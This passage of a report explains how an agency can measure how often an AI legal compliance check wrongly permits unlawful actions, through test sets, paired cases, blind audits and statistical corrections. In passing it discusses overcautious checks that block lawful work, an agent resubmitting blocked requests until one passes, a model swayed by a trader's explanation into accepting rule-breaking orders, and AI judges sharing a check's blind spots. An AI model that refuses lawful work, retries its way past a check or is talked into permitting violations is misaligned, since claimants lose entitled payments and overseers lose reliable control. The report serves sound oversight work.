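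Diamantis's standard would rise as AI systems improved, an advantage over a fixed human baseline, but it could also fall. Suppose people handle a tenth of cases and cause injury in 1% of those, while AI systems handle the rest and cause injury in 3.5% on average. The combined rate is 3.25%, so a system that causes injury in 3% of cases would pass, even though its rate is three times the human one. The standard also depends on someone noticing the injuries, a serious weakness when a claimant may never learn that she was exempt from a deduction.

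### Unsettled law and excessive caution

Measuring a false permission rate requires a correct answer to compare each decision against. When the law is unsettled, the agency has to choose how to define that answer. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent might decide by predicting what a court would do. They also ask whether the agent should follow the text of a statute strictly or give weight to its purpose. Two checks could disagree about the same action because their designers answered that question differently, and a test with an answer key based on one approach would count the other check's decision as an error.

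Many rules require a judgment about what is reasonable, and the answer may depend on how people judge. One study discussed at the workshop found that when deciding whether someone was negligent, language models, like human jurors, give more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness. Most scholars favor giving more weight to cost and effectiveness. A check might therefore predict a jury's verdict well and still disagree with many legal experts.

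A very cautious check also causes harm. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to attack a lawful target and so endangers the soldiers who depend on it. In civilian work, the harm is more often a late benefit payment or a customer who can't close an account. AI developers already face this trade-off between refusing too much and refusing too little, and how they handle it may affect whether the public accepts law-following agents.

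False blocks can also affect some groups more than others. A model might learn that men commit more violent crime and refuse a man's request that it would grant to a woman, which could break antidiscrimination law. An overall false block rate of 10% could mean 5% for one group and 15% for another of the same size, so an agency would have to measure each group separately.

Even an error-free check could enforce some rules more strictly than legislators expected. For example, regulators now enforce data protection law selectively, and automatic compliance would put into effect provisions that hardly anyone applies. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude from the research on perfect enforcement that agents should probably not follow every law perfectly. They report no consensus on whether law-following agents would repeat the flaws of earlier automated enforcement. This objection is weaker for a government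 agency, which should not be able to ignore a claimant's exemption because officials seldom apply it.

### When to permit, block or escalate

The best decision depends on how likely the action is to be unlawful and on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the action is unlawful, given everything the check has found. Let *P* be the cost of permitting an unlawful action, *B* the cost of blocking a lawful one and *E* the cost of having a person review it. If the person always decides correctly, the expected costs are

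- permit: *pP*
- block: (1 − *p*)*B*
- escalate: *E*

Let *p* be the probability that an action is unlawful, *P* the cost of permitting an unlawful action, *B* the cost of blocking a lawful one and *E* the cost of escalating to a review. On average, permitting is cheaper than escalating when *p* is below *E* / *P*, and blocking is cheaper than escalating when *p* is above 1 − *E* / *B*. If permitting an unlawful deduction costs $500, blocking a lawful one costs $50 and a review costs $10, the check should permit deductions with less than a 2% chance of being unlawful, block those with more than an 80% chance and escalate the rest.

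These thresholds would change how an agency used the check in the invented example. When 2% of proposed actions are unlawful, an action that passes on its first attempt has a 0.36% chance of being unlawful, so the agency can reasonably permit it. An action the check would block has only about a 15% chance of being unlawful, so it should go to a person. So should an action that passes on its second attempt, which has a 3% chance.

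When 20% of proposed actions are unlawful, even an action permitted on the first attempt has a 4.3% chance of being unlawful, which is above the 2% threshold. A blocked action has a 68% chance of being unlawful, which is still below the 80% threshold. Every action should then go to a person, so the agency would gain nothing from letting this check decide alone.

If nobody is available to review actions, the check is better than no check only if it prevents more harm than its false blocks cause. At the 2% base rate, it prevents 168 unlawful actions and wrongly blocks 980 lawful ones, so an unlawful action must do more than 980 / 168, or about 5.8, times as much harm as a false block. In the deduction example the ratio is 10, so the check is worthwhile, but it might not be for a minor paperwork rule.

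Some harms are hard to express in dollars, and an agency may reasonably refuse to weigh a violation of someone's constitutional rights against the cost of a delay. It can treat *P* as extremely large for those actions, which in practice means a person reviews all of them. Reviewers also make mistakes, as the lawyer in *Farris* did after six hours with his draft. If reviewers miss 30% of unlawful deductions, escalation prevents less harm, and the threshold for permitting rises from 2% to about 2.9%.

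*p* is the hardest number to obtain. A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute. GPT-6 Luna, for example, stated high confidence in wrong holdings. An agency can estimate *p* from the check's measured error rates and the base rate for each type of action, but only if it has tested the check on actions it knows to be unlawful.

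## Building a test set that reveals false permissions

To measure a check's false permission rate before using it, an agency needs a set of proposed actions that it already knows to be lawful or unlawful. The benefits agency could prepare several hundred proposed deductions and have lawyers decide whether each is lawful. It would then run the whole check on them, without moving any money, and count the unlawful deductions that the check permits.

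### What a test case contains

A test case is a proposed action with its facts, place and date. For example, on December 4, 2023, an agent for the Montana agency proposes to deduct a food-stamp debt from a claimant's weekly payment. The department's mistake caused the debt. The claimant reported the possible mistake on October 2 and has had no reply. The correct decision is to block the deduction. The check should receive these facts as they would appear in the agency's records, because with a lawyer's summary the test would skip the step in which software describes the action.

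The correct answer is permit, block or unsettled, where "unsettled" means the law does not determine whether the action is allowed. The check can permit, block or escalate.

| Correct answer | Check permits | Check blocks | Check escalates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | Correct | False block | Needless review |
| Block | False permission | Correct | Violation held for a person |
| Unsettled | Unsupported permission | Unsupported block | Correct |

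Each test case must contain the facts needed to decide it, but many published tests include cases that don't. Shang and colleagues reviewed the 12,000 test cases of PolicyGuardBench, the benchmark of web-agent policies, and found only 4,640 in which the visible information settled the answer and agreed with the label. In 207 of the others, the visible information pointed to a different answer from the label, and many more lacked the information needed to decide. *Legal RAG Bench* gives an example of a question with missing facts from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of hard questions. The question asks who owns two plots of land after a mix-up with the deeds, but does not name the state or country.

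Real records also have gaps, so the agency should include some cases with a decisive fact removed. The check should escalate these cases, and the agency should count them separately. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a study in which models instead silently assumed the missing facts and answered 41.1% of the time.

### How many unlawful actions to include

If 2% of proposed deductions are unlawful, a random sample of 400 will contain about eight unlawful ones. If a check catches seven of the eight, its measured catch rate is 88%, but the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 53% to 98%, which is too wide to be useful. The agency should therefore choose the cases deliberately, for example 200 unlawful deductions and 200 lawful ones.

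Suppose the check catches 168 of the 200 unlawful deductions, or 84%. The 95% interval is then about 78% to 88%, so the false permission rate is probably between 12% and 22%. These figures come from the Wilson formula, one of the methods that Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend for small tests:

(*p* + *z*² / 2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n* + *z*² / 4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*² / *n*)

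Here *p* is the share caught, *n* is the number of unlawful cases and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The more familiar formula, *p* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*), gives almost the same interval in this example but fails when a check makes few or no errors. If the check caught all 200 cases, the familiar formula would give an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval would still include false permission rates of up to 1.9%. If only ten of the cases involve a particular rule and the check catches all ten, it could still miss up to 28% of violations of that rule.

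Both formulas assume that the cases are independent. Suppose the 200 unlawful cases were ten variations on each of 20 rules, and the check always caught violations of 17 rules and never caught violations of the other three. It would catch 85% of the cases, but the agency would have only 20 independent results, so the interval would run from 64% to 95%. Bowyer and colleagues found that a standard correction for related questions also gives unreliable intervals in small tests. An agency learns more by testing many rules with a few cases each than by writing many versions of the same case.

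Because the test contains far more unlawful actions than real work does, some of its results need reweighting. If the check also blocks 20 of the 200 lawful deductions, 89% of its blocks in the test are correct. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that flag unethical behavior, recalculates this kind of figure for a realistic base rate:

share of blocks that are correct = *uc* / (*uc* + (1 − *u*)*b*)

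where *c* is the share of unlawful actions that the check catches, and *u* and *b* are again the base rate and the share of lawful actions that it blocks. The error rates here match those of the invented example, so at a base rate of 2% only 15% of the blocks would be correct, and the unlawful share of permits would fall from 15% in the test to 0.36%. Medical researchers have run into the same problem with software that looks for early signs of cancer in the esophagus. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) reports that performance fell substantially at realistic rates of disease.

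The false permission rate depends on the mix of violations, but not on how many actions are unlawful. Suppose a check permits 5% of deductions that the state has no power to make and 40% of those that an exemption forbids. A test with equal numbers of each would give a false permission rate of 22.5%. If nine in ten real violations were of the first kind, the rate in use would be 8.5%, and if nine in ten were of the second kind, it would be 36.5%. The agency should report a rate for each kind of violation so that it can recalculate the overall rate once it knows how often each kind occurs.

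### Labeling the cases

The lawyers need a common standard for deciding whether an authority really allows or forbids an action. Taranukhin and Shwartz offer one in their account of "legal warrant", the relation between a legal claim and an authority that justifies making it. The authority has to exist, and it also has to pass several tests:

- Jurisdiction: it applies in the place where the agent acts.
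- Date: it was in force at the relevant time.
- Forum: it governs the court or agency that is handling the matter.
- Procedural posture: it applies at the stage the case has reached, which may depend on whether the claimant is still appealing the finding that she owes money.
- Source status: it has the legal force that the claim gives it. A page of frequently asked questions on an agency's website does not have the force of a statute.
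- Support: it establishes the claim, and the facts meet its conditions.

Taranukhin and Shwartz divide support into seven labels. The examples here apply them to the food-stamp deduction.

| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct support | Alabama's deduction statute, cited for an Alabama debt that meets its conditions |
| Inferential support | Montana's subsection (7), read together with the welfare statute it refers to, cited for a claimant's exemption |
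| Partial support | Montana's subsection (3), cited for deducting every food-stamp debt |
| Contradiction | Montana's exemption, cited for deducting from a claimant who meets it |
| No address | Michigan's provision on sharing information with the US Department of Agriculture, cited as a power to deduct |
| Out of scope | Alabama's statute, cited for an Alaska claimant |
| Unsettled | A statute whose application to this kind of debt has divided the courts |

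The lawyers should label a deduction "permit" only if they find direct or inferential support for the state's power to deduct and conclude that no exemption applies. They can't cite a text for the absence of an exemption. Taranukhin and Shwartz let a labeler record that no authority exists instead of citing one. The agency should also have its lawyers note where they looked, so that someone can check the search.

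The lawyers should save a copy of each source as it stood on the date of the case. If the law changes, the old case can stay in the set to test whether the check applies the right version, and a new case can cover the new rule.

Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that this kind of work takes 125 to 250 expert hours for 250 questions in a narrow area of law, or 30 to 60 minutes each. At that pace, 400 deductions would take 200 to 400 hours. Code can label some conditions faster. In Luo, Jiang and colleagues' *ReguSim* (2026), a simulated stock market, a program checks whether each order breaks a rule, such as a 10% limit on daily price changes. The benefits agency could label the 30-day condition this way, but not whose mistake caused the debt.

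### When the experts disagree

At least two lawyers should label each case without seeing each other's answers. They will often disagree. The raters in *PreAct-Bench* scored behavior from 0 to 5, and their average agreement was 0.469 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The reason for a disagreement determines what to do about it. If one lawyer overlooked a provision, the other can point it out and they can correct the label. If they assumed different facts, the case needs rewriting. If they have read the same texts and still disagree about what the law requires, the right label may be "unsettled". A majority vote would hide this by making a two-to-one split look as certain as a unanimous answer. The agency should keep the original labels as well as the final one.

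Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend reporting agreement separately for each part of the labeling. Lawyers may agree almost every time on whether a source exists but much less often on whether it supports a claim by inference, so a single average would not show which labels to trust.

*CALRK-Bench* (2026), a test on Korean law, excludes cases with controversial interpretations. This makes the scoring cleaner, but the test can't show whether a system recognizes an unsettled question. An agency that left these cases out of its own test set wouldn't learn how often its check permits actions whose legality is in doubt.

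### Pooling what several systems find

Lawyers can also agree on a wrong answer because they all missed the same statute, as the gaps in the Labor Department's survey show. One remedy is to run several search systems on every case before settling the labels, combine all the provisions they find into one list, and have the lawyers review it without knowing which system found each provision.

The results from Afane and colleagues show both the value and the limits of pooling. On three types of question, they checked every yes answer that conflicted with the Labor Department's survey. The survey was wrong in 7 of 9 cases for STARA, 3 of 8 for Lexis+ AI and 5 of 47 for Westlaw AI. But for two of these types, self-employment programs and alternative base periods, the commercial tools found no missing laws beyond those STARA found, so adding them to the pool would have given the lawyers more work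 without improving the answer key. A pool is more useful if its members search in different ways, for example by keyword, by meaning, by following cross-references or by reading a whole chapter of the code.

The overlap between two searches gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. If the lawyers find 40 provisions, a system finds 45 and 36 are on both lists, an estimate of the total is

40 × 45 / 36 = 50

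Together they have found 49, so about one is still missing. This assumes the two searches miss provisions independently of each other. If both tend to miss the ones with unusual wording, the true number is higher. The lawyers should therefore also sample cases in which nobody found a relevant rule and read the surrounding parts of the code themselves.

Everyone must also answer the same question. Michigan's code still contains a benefit calculation that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000, and Indiana's contains one for claims filed before July 2012. Afane and colleagues' prompts did not specify whether such expired rules counted. Giving every test case a date removes this ambiguity, and the instructions should state whether regulations count as well as statutes.

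### Paired cases

A check that blocks every deduction will catch every unlawful one, so it can score well on individual cases for the wrong reason. Paired cases expose this because they differ in one detail that reverses the correct decision, and the check gets credit only if it decides both correctly.

| What changes | Version to permit | Version to block |
|---|---|---|
| State | Claimant in Alabama | Claimant in Alaska |
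| State | Claimant in West Virginia | Claimant in Michigan |
| Date | Montana, before the 2007 amendment on agency error took effect | Montana, after it took effect |
| Exception | Montana claimant never reported the department's mistake | She reported it and had no reply for two months |

These labels apply only if the facts meet every other condition and the lawyers have found no other rule that changes the result. Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI each answered correctly for Alabama or Alaska but not both, so neither would get credit for that pair.

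*AgentAbstain* uses this design for office tasks, with 263 pairs in which an agent should act in one version and refuse or ask a question in the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. One that acts at random with probability *q* gets both versions right *q*(1 − *q*) of the time, which is at most 25%. The best of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the models scored below 50%.

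Date pairs are the hardest to find. *CALRK-Bench* has 100 questions on changes in the law, but only eight concern amendments to statutes. Most of the others concern new precedents or laws that a court struck down. Date pairs also require an index that contains the old text and the dates when it applied. If the index has only current law, the check should escalate the earlier case.

A check's decision can change for reasons unrelated to the rule or fact being tested. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, gave models the facts of human rights cases and changed which article of the European Convention they had to apply. The decision changed in 31% to 59% of cases, depending on the model. But rewording the question without changing its meaning also changed 14% to 23% of decisions. The agency should therefore add control pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, such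 as the claimant's name, and measure how often the decision changes.

The two versions of a main pair also need different correct answers, since two different laws can lead to the same result. In a related test on confidentiality agreements, only 12 of the 30 pairs given to each model had different correct answers. On those 12, the models changed their answer only 50% to 67% of the time. Across all the tests, the models named the authority they had been asked about in 67% to 100% of their answers, so naming the right law was poor evidence that the decision depended on it. These were fairly small models and small samples, and stronger models may do better.

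Another useful pair of test cases presents the same action with and without the agent's reasons. In *ReguSim*, Claude Fable accepted more orders that broke the rules when it could see the trader's explanation. An explicit instruction to check the order reduced this error.

### Locating the fault

When the check permits an unlawful deduction, the agency needs to know which step to repair. It can find out by rerunning the case with one part of the process changed.

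One such test is to give the model the correct provisions by hand. If the decision becomes correct, then probably either the original search missed the right text or the selection step dropped it. If the decision is still wrong, the model has misread the law or the facts, or a later step has changed its answer, and better search alone would not fix the problem. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) found many such errors in medicine, where models answered incorrectly even when given the correct case report. For several leading models, more than 40% of these errors came from doing a different task from the one in the question. A compliance check could similarly decide that the claimant owes the money and overlook the separate question of whether the state may deduct it.

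This test gives better evidence than sorting errors from the system's logs. *Legal RAG Bench* classes a wrong answer as a retrieval error if it is based on the retrieved text but the search missed the right passage. However, the model might have misread that passage even if the search had found it, and the only way to find out is to supply it.

The software that processes the model's answer can also cause errors. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, tested a fact-checking system on 293 claims, first with small collections of relevant evidence and then with the full collections. With the small collections, the system wrongly answered "not enough information" on 34 claims, even though the model had received the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model had declined to decide 15 of those 33, and automatic validation rules had overturned its decision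 on the other 18. An agency should therefore record the model's decision before and after any such rules run. With the full collections, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, so a test on a few hand-picked statutes would make a check look better than it is.

The agency can also remove the controlling provision from the index, much as Demir removed the correct holding from his multiple-choice questions. If it removes Alabama's deduction statute, the check should block or escalate the Alabama deduction because the index no longer contains authority for it. If the check still permits the deduction, the model is relying on memory or on an unrelated provision. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) notes that in question answering, models often answer correctly from memory when they lack sufficient context.

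Removing an exception from the index gives different information. If the agency removes the Montana welfare statute but leaves the unemployment statute that refers to it, the check should detect that the cited statute is missing and escalate. If the check permits the deduction, it does not follow cross-references reliably. When no remaining text mentions the exception, even a careful reader might permit the action, so the test shows how much the decision depends on a complete index, not how well the model reads.

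Repeating the same request measures how much the decision varies by chance. Pavlíček and colleagues found that identical requests sometimes received different verdicts, possibly because of how the server stored earlier prompts, though they did not isolate the cause. If the check permits an unlawful deduction in one of five runs, an agent that resubmits blocked requests will probably get permission eventually. Five runs of one case still count as one case when calculating the margin of error.

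Rewording the request tests the search as well as the model. If the new wording retrieves different statutes and the decision changes, the agency should look first at how the check forms its queries. If the statutes are the same but the decision changes more often than on exact repeats, the wording is affecting the model's decision.

### Limits of the test

If a model saw the test cases and their answers in training, a high score partly measures memory. The model is supposed to use the public statutes, but the agency should keep its cases and labels private and replace some of them for each new test. *AgentAbstain* has software that generates fresh cases for this reason. New amendments are another good source of cases, because a model can't have memorized a change made after its training ended.

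The agency can also spoil a private test by using it too often. If it tries 20 prompts on the same 400 cases and keeps the best one, that prompt's score will probably be too high. Shang and colleagues warn that some of their results have this weakness because they used test results to choose between prompts. The agency should tune the check on one set of cases and measure it once on another.

AI judges could label many more cases than lawyers, but a judge that usually agrees with the lawyers can still give a badly wrong false permission rate. Suppose the lawyers find 32 false permissions among the 200 unlawful cases, and an AI judge agrees with them on 380 of all 400 decisions, or 95%. If the 20 disagreements are all false permissions that the judge accepted, the judge will report a rate of 6% instead of 16%. This could easily happen if the judge and the check use similar models that miss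 the same exception. *Legal RAG Bench* used GPT-5.2 to grade answers, including GPT-5.2's own, although the benchmark's developers found the grading 99% accurate in an internal review.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises researchers never to run statistical tests directly on a judge's raw scores, even when its agreement with people is high. He recommends having people label a sample and using it to correct the judge's results. In its simplest form, the correction is

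corrected rate = judge's rate on all cases + (lawyers' rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge finds a 6% false permission rate in 2,000 unlawful cases. On a random sample of 200 of them, the lawyers find a rate of 16% and the judge finds 7%. Adding the 9-point difference to the judge's 6% gives a corrected rate of 15%. The correction is only as good as the lawyers' labels, so if the lawyers have missed a statute too, the corrected rate will still be wrong.

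Some actions raise legal questions that no court or legislature has settled, so even a perfect search with unlimited time would not find an answer. Permission for one of these actions is neither clearly correct nor clearly false, and how the agency counts such cases can change its headline figure. Suppose the test has 20 unsettled cases in addition to the 200 unlawful ones, and the check permits 15 of the unsettled ones. If the agency leaves out the unsettled cases, the false permission rate is 32 / 200, or 16%. If it treats them as unlawful, the rate is 47 / 220, or 21%. Reporting 16% and stating separately that the check permitted 15 of 20 unsettled actions would be more informative than either rate alone.

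## Estimating false permissions in live use

A test set shows how a check handles violations that someone anticipated. Once the check is deciding on real payments, the benefits agency also needs to know how many unlawful deductions the check permits. Complaints are a poor guide because false permissions usually go unnoticed. Drug regulators have a similar problem with side effects. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using spontaneous reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

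The agency therefore has to pick permits at random and have people search the law themselves to decide whether each one was lawful. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, argues that redoing the work is the only way to find what an AI tool has left out.

### The elusion test

Lawyers do something like this in electronic discovery, the search for documents that one side in a lawsuit must give the other. They sort a collection into responsive documents, which the other side has asked for, and discards. They then read a random sample of the discards to estimate what they have missed. This is called an elusion test because it estimates elusion, the share of the discards that are responsive.

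In the patent case *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents it had set aside and found two more responsive ones, according to the opinion on FindLaw. That suggests it missed about 490 documents in total, but because the sample turned up only two, the 95% interval runs from about 60 to 1,800.

A compliance check's permits correspond to the documents that lawyers discard in a document review, because the check has examined each of these actions and found no violation. Elusion, the share of discarded documents that are responsive, corresponds to the share of permits that are unlawful. The share of responsive documents that the lawyers missed corresponds to the false permission rate, which is the share of unlawful actions that the check permits. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (2026), warn against confusing the two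 measures. In their example, a million documents include 100,000 responsive ones, and the lawyers discard 900,000. If 5% of the discards are responsive, the lawyers have missed 45,000 documents, or 45% of the responsive ones.

Sampling only the documents that software set aside can miss mistakes made by human reviewers. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave LLP published a comparison of two ways to review about 45,000 documents on the marketing of opioids. In one, software chose which documents a team of 24 people would read. A sample of the documents the team never saw contained nothing responsive, so the software reported that the review had found 100% of the responsive documents. An expert then read 1,000 documents drawn at random from the whole collection, without knowing the earlier decisions, and the estimate dropped to 64%. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* explains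 that the team had wrongly rejected responsive documents, which the software's sample did not cover.

An agency would make the same mistake if it audited only the permits the check issued on its own, because staff also approve some of the actions the check escalates. If the check escalates 84% of unlawful actions and staff recognize 75% of those, the agency stops only 63% of all unlawful actions.

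A better model is the protocol that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ordered in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018). When a party used software to choose documents, it had to sample 500 documents it had identified as responsive, 500 that people had rejected and 2,000 that nobody had read. An expert on the case then judged all 3,000 in one batch, without knowing which group each came from. An agency could likewise mix automatic permits, staff approvals and blocks in one blind review.

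Maura Grossman, who signed that order as special master, has defended blind review at length. In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, Grossman and Cormack (2021) compare reviewers who know the earlier decision to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner. A reviewer who knows that the check permitted every action she is reviewing may expect them all to be lawful.

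### Where the analogy fails

Williams says discovery is measurable because the task is to classify a fixed set of documents, people can establish the right answer for a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is itself a rate. He argues that AI-written legal documents lack all three properties, partly because each document is unique. Compliance checks are easier to measure than those documents because each check ends by permitting, blocking or escalating, however long its explanation. The agency can draw a random sample from its log of decisions and count the errors.

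Labeling time is a bigger obstacle. A lawyer can often tell whether an email is responsive by reading it, but judging whether a deduction was lawful requires statutes and agency files that aren't in the log. If each case takes 30 to 60 minutes to label, as Taranukhin and Shwartz expect, 1,000 permits will take 500 to 1,000 hours.

The standard for compliance checks also differs from the one for document review. The *Broiler Chicken* order treats recall of around 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review. An agency could hardly cite that range to defend stopping only 75% of unlawful deductions, and even one disclosure of someone's medical record may be unacceptable, however high the recall.

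By the time an auditor reads a permit, the agent has usually acted, whereas a party to a lawsuit can still hand over a missed document late. For irreversible actions, the agency could hold a random sample of permits until a person has reviewed them. This would delay a few lawful actions, but it would let reviewers stop any violations they recognize in the sample.

### What a sample of 1,000 permits can show

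In the invented example with a 2% base rate, the check permitted 8,852 of 10,000 proposed actions, and 32 of those permits were unlawful. The agency does not know how many were unlawful. Suppose it reviews 1,000 permits chosen at random and finds four unlawful ones. It would estimate that 0.4% of all permits, or about 35, are unlawful. An exact binomial interval runs from about 0.1% to 1.0%, so the true number is probably between 10 and 90.

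This sample cannot give the false permission rate, because that also depends on how many unlawful actions the check blocked. If it blocked 1,000 of them, 35 unlawful permits would mean a rate of about 3%. If it blocked 15, the rate would be 70%. The agency therefore has to sample the blocks as well.

| Decision | Number | Reviewed | Found unlawful | Estimated unlawful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
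| Permit | 8,852 | 1,000 | 4 | 35 |
| Block | 1,148 | 300 | 44 | 168 |

The estimated false permission rate is 35 / (35 + 168), or about 17%. If the true number of unlawful permits is between 10 and 90, the rate is between 5% and 35%, and the uncertainty about the blocks widens that range a little. The usual shortcut for combining such uncertainties makes the interval too narrow. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) found that a normal approximation used in legal discovery frequently produces intervals that miss the true recall too often.

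Vendors can make a small sample sound more precise than it is. Grossman and Cormack object to the phrase "margin of error of ±5% at a 95% confidence level", which in practice means a random sample of 385 documents. That margin applies to a simple percentage, and the margin for recall is several times larger. A random sample of 385 permits in the example would contain no unlawful ones about a quarter of the time. The agency might then report finding no violations, although that result would be consistent with up to 69 unlawful permits and a false permission rate of up to about 29%.

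### When the reviewers find nothing

If a share *t* of permits is unlawful, the chance that *n* independently chosen permits are all lawful is (1 − *t*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *t* gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. After 1,000 reviews with no violations, the unlawful share could be as high as 0.3%, or about 27 of the 8,852 permits. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 reviews with no violations.

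*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. The same question applies to an audit, because the rule assumes the reviewers would recognize every violation in the sample. If they recognize only half, the upper bound doubles to 6/*n*.

The cases also have to be chosen independently. If the agency picks each permit at random from its log, the bound holds for that log even when many permits depend on the same statute. But if it picks 150 tasks and reviews all 20 steps in each, it has 3,000 permits and only 150 independent choices. A clean sample from this year's log is also weak evidence about next year's permits if the agent starts handling a new kind of debt.

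### Mistakes by the reviewers

Suppose the reviewers wrongly judge 1% of lawful permits to be unlawful. In the sample of 1,000, they will report about ten false violations along with the four real ones. The agency will then estimate that 1.4% of its permits, or 124, were unlawful, when the right estimate is 35. A 1% error rate would be very good for lawyers working on contested questions, but the false findings still outnumber the real ones because the sample contains 249 lawful permits for every unlawful one.

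Epidemiologists correct for false positives with a formula that also works here. Let *r* be the share of permits that the reviewers condemn, *s* the share of unlawful permits that they recognize and *w* the share of lawful permits that they wrongly condemn. With *t* again the true unlawful share,

*r* = *st* + *w*(1 − *t*)

and solving for *t* gives

*t* = (*r* − *w*) / (*s* − *w*)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives in the same way. If the reviewers condemn 1.4% of permits, recognize 90% of the unlawful ones and wrongly condemn 1% of the lawful ones, the corrected share of unlawful permits is 0.4 / 89, or about 0.45%. The formula cannot be used when *s* equals *w*, because the reviewers then condemn lawful and unlawful permits at the same rate, and their verdicts provide no information about how many are unlawful.

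The correction works only if the agency knows *w* very accurately. Suppose it gives the reviewers 500 permits that it knows to be lawful, and they condemn five. The 95% interval for *w* is then 0.4% to 2.3%, and the corrected share could be anything from zero to about 1.1%. The value of *w* also depends on how hard the cases are. In *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of alarms from industrial vibration sensors, reviewers had a false-positive rate of 58% in a blind test on hard cases. The researchers assumed a rate of 5% to 10% for clearer cases and corrected each group separately. An agency that measured its reviewers on easy deductions would correct too little for difficult ones.

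A second review is more useful than the formula when the reviewers find so few permits unlawful. Only 14 need it in this example. The agency can mix these with permits that the first reviewers cleared, so that another lawyer searches the law again for each one without knowing the first decision. If the second lawyer also wrongly found 1% of lawful permits unlawful, independently of the first, almost none of the ten false findings would remain. More would remain in practice, because lawyers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases.

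Evidence from legal discovery suggests that a second review changes many decisions. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) re-examines the Redgrave comparison and reports that the expert rejected 61% of the documents that first-level reviewers had marked responsive. The firm later showed him an AI tool's reasons for marking as responsive 151 documents he had rejected, and he changed his mind about ten. Cameron notes in *Gen AI TAR* that the tool's reasons may have corrected him or merely persuaded him. No more senior reviewer checked the changes, and nobody tested whether the tool's reasons could also persuade him to reject documents he had accepted.

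The agency can avoid this ambiguity by recording each reviewer's decision before showing her the check's reasons, and by having someone else review any decision she then changes. It should also give some cleared permits a second review, because the first reviewers will have missed some violations. A third lawyer should settle disagreements, because counting only the violations that both reviewers find would miss real ones. If two lawyers each recognize 90% of violations independently, both will recognize only 81%.

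### High-stakes actions and planted cases

A simple random sample spends most of the reviewers' time on routine actions. Suppose that 800 of the 8,852 permits disclosed personal data and the other 8,052 were small payments. A random sample of 1,000 would include only about 90 disclosures. The agency could instead review 400 disclosures and 600 payments. If six disclosures and one payment were unlawful, it would estimate the totals separately:

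- disclosures: 800 × 6 / 400 = 12
- payments: 8,052 × 1 / 600 ≈ 13

That makes about 25 unlawful permits, or 0.29% of all permits. The raw rate in the sample is higher, at 0.7% (seven violations in 1,000 reviews), because disclosures make up a much larger share of the sample than of the log.

*The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) used the same weighting to check a survey of research papers. A second reader read 122 of the 591 papers still marked as rejected, including at least two from each of 41 categories, and found seven that belonged in the survey. That is 5.7% of the papers read, or 4.5% after weighting, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 8.4%. As the paper acknowledges, this estimate does not cover papers that the original searches never returned. An audit of permits has the same limit if an agent can act without calling the check, so the agency should also compare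 the check's log with its own payment and email records.

The agency has reason to sample high-stakes actions, second attempts, and permits issued after a search found nothing more heavily. Every other type of action still needs some chance of selection, because if the agency skips the types it considers safe, it won't find out if it was wrong about one of them.

Random sampling turns up few violations, but the agency can add more by planting cases. It sends the live check an action it knows to be unlawful, with the payment or message disabled, and records the decision. With 200 planted cases, it can estimate the false permission rate about as precisely as with a test set of that size, and the cases pass through the same software and index as real work. To measure *s* and *w*, the agency can also plant known cases among the permits it sends to reviewers.

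Planted cases contain only the violations that somebody thought to plant. The random audit tests whether these resemble real violations. If the check misses 5% of planted violations but its estimated false permission rate in the audit is 17%, with an interval that excludes 5%, the real violations are probably harder to catch. The agency should then use the violations it finds in the audit to write better planted cases.

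### After the law, the index or the model changes

An estimate applies to the check as it was when it made the sampled decisions. Williams notes that an unchanged tool can start giving outdated answers when a legislature amends a statute or a court overrules a case, and that a model's performance is often unstable even within a named version. A new index can omit a statute that the old one had, and a new agent can propose different actions to the same check. The agency should rerun its planted cases after each known change, and also at regular intervals in case a vendor has made an unannounced change.

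The random audit may be slow to detect a change. Suppose the agency reviews 20 permits a week, and the check misses an amendment that makes 5% of permits unlawful. By the rule of three, the agency needs about 60 reviews, or three weeks, for a 95% chance of sampling at least one unlawful permit. If the amendment affects only 0.5% of permits, it needs about 600 reviews, or more than half a year. When the agency knows which statute has changed, it can find the affected permits in its log and review them immediately.

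The agency should do the same whenever the audit finds a false permission, since other claimants with the same facts have probably lost money too. But it has to keep these extra findings out of the estimate from the random sample. Otherwise, one unlawful permit that leads the agency to 50 similar ones would make the check look far worse than it is. The agency also needs separate estimates for before and after a change, because an average of the two could hide a sharp increase in false permissions.

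### What a published audit should report

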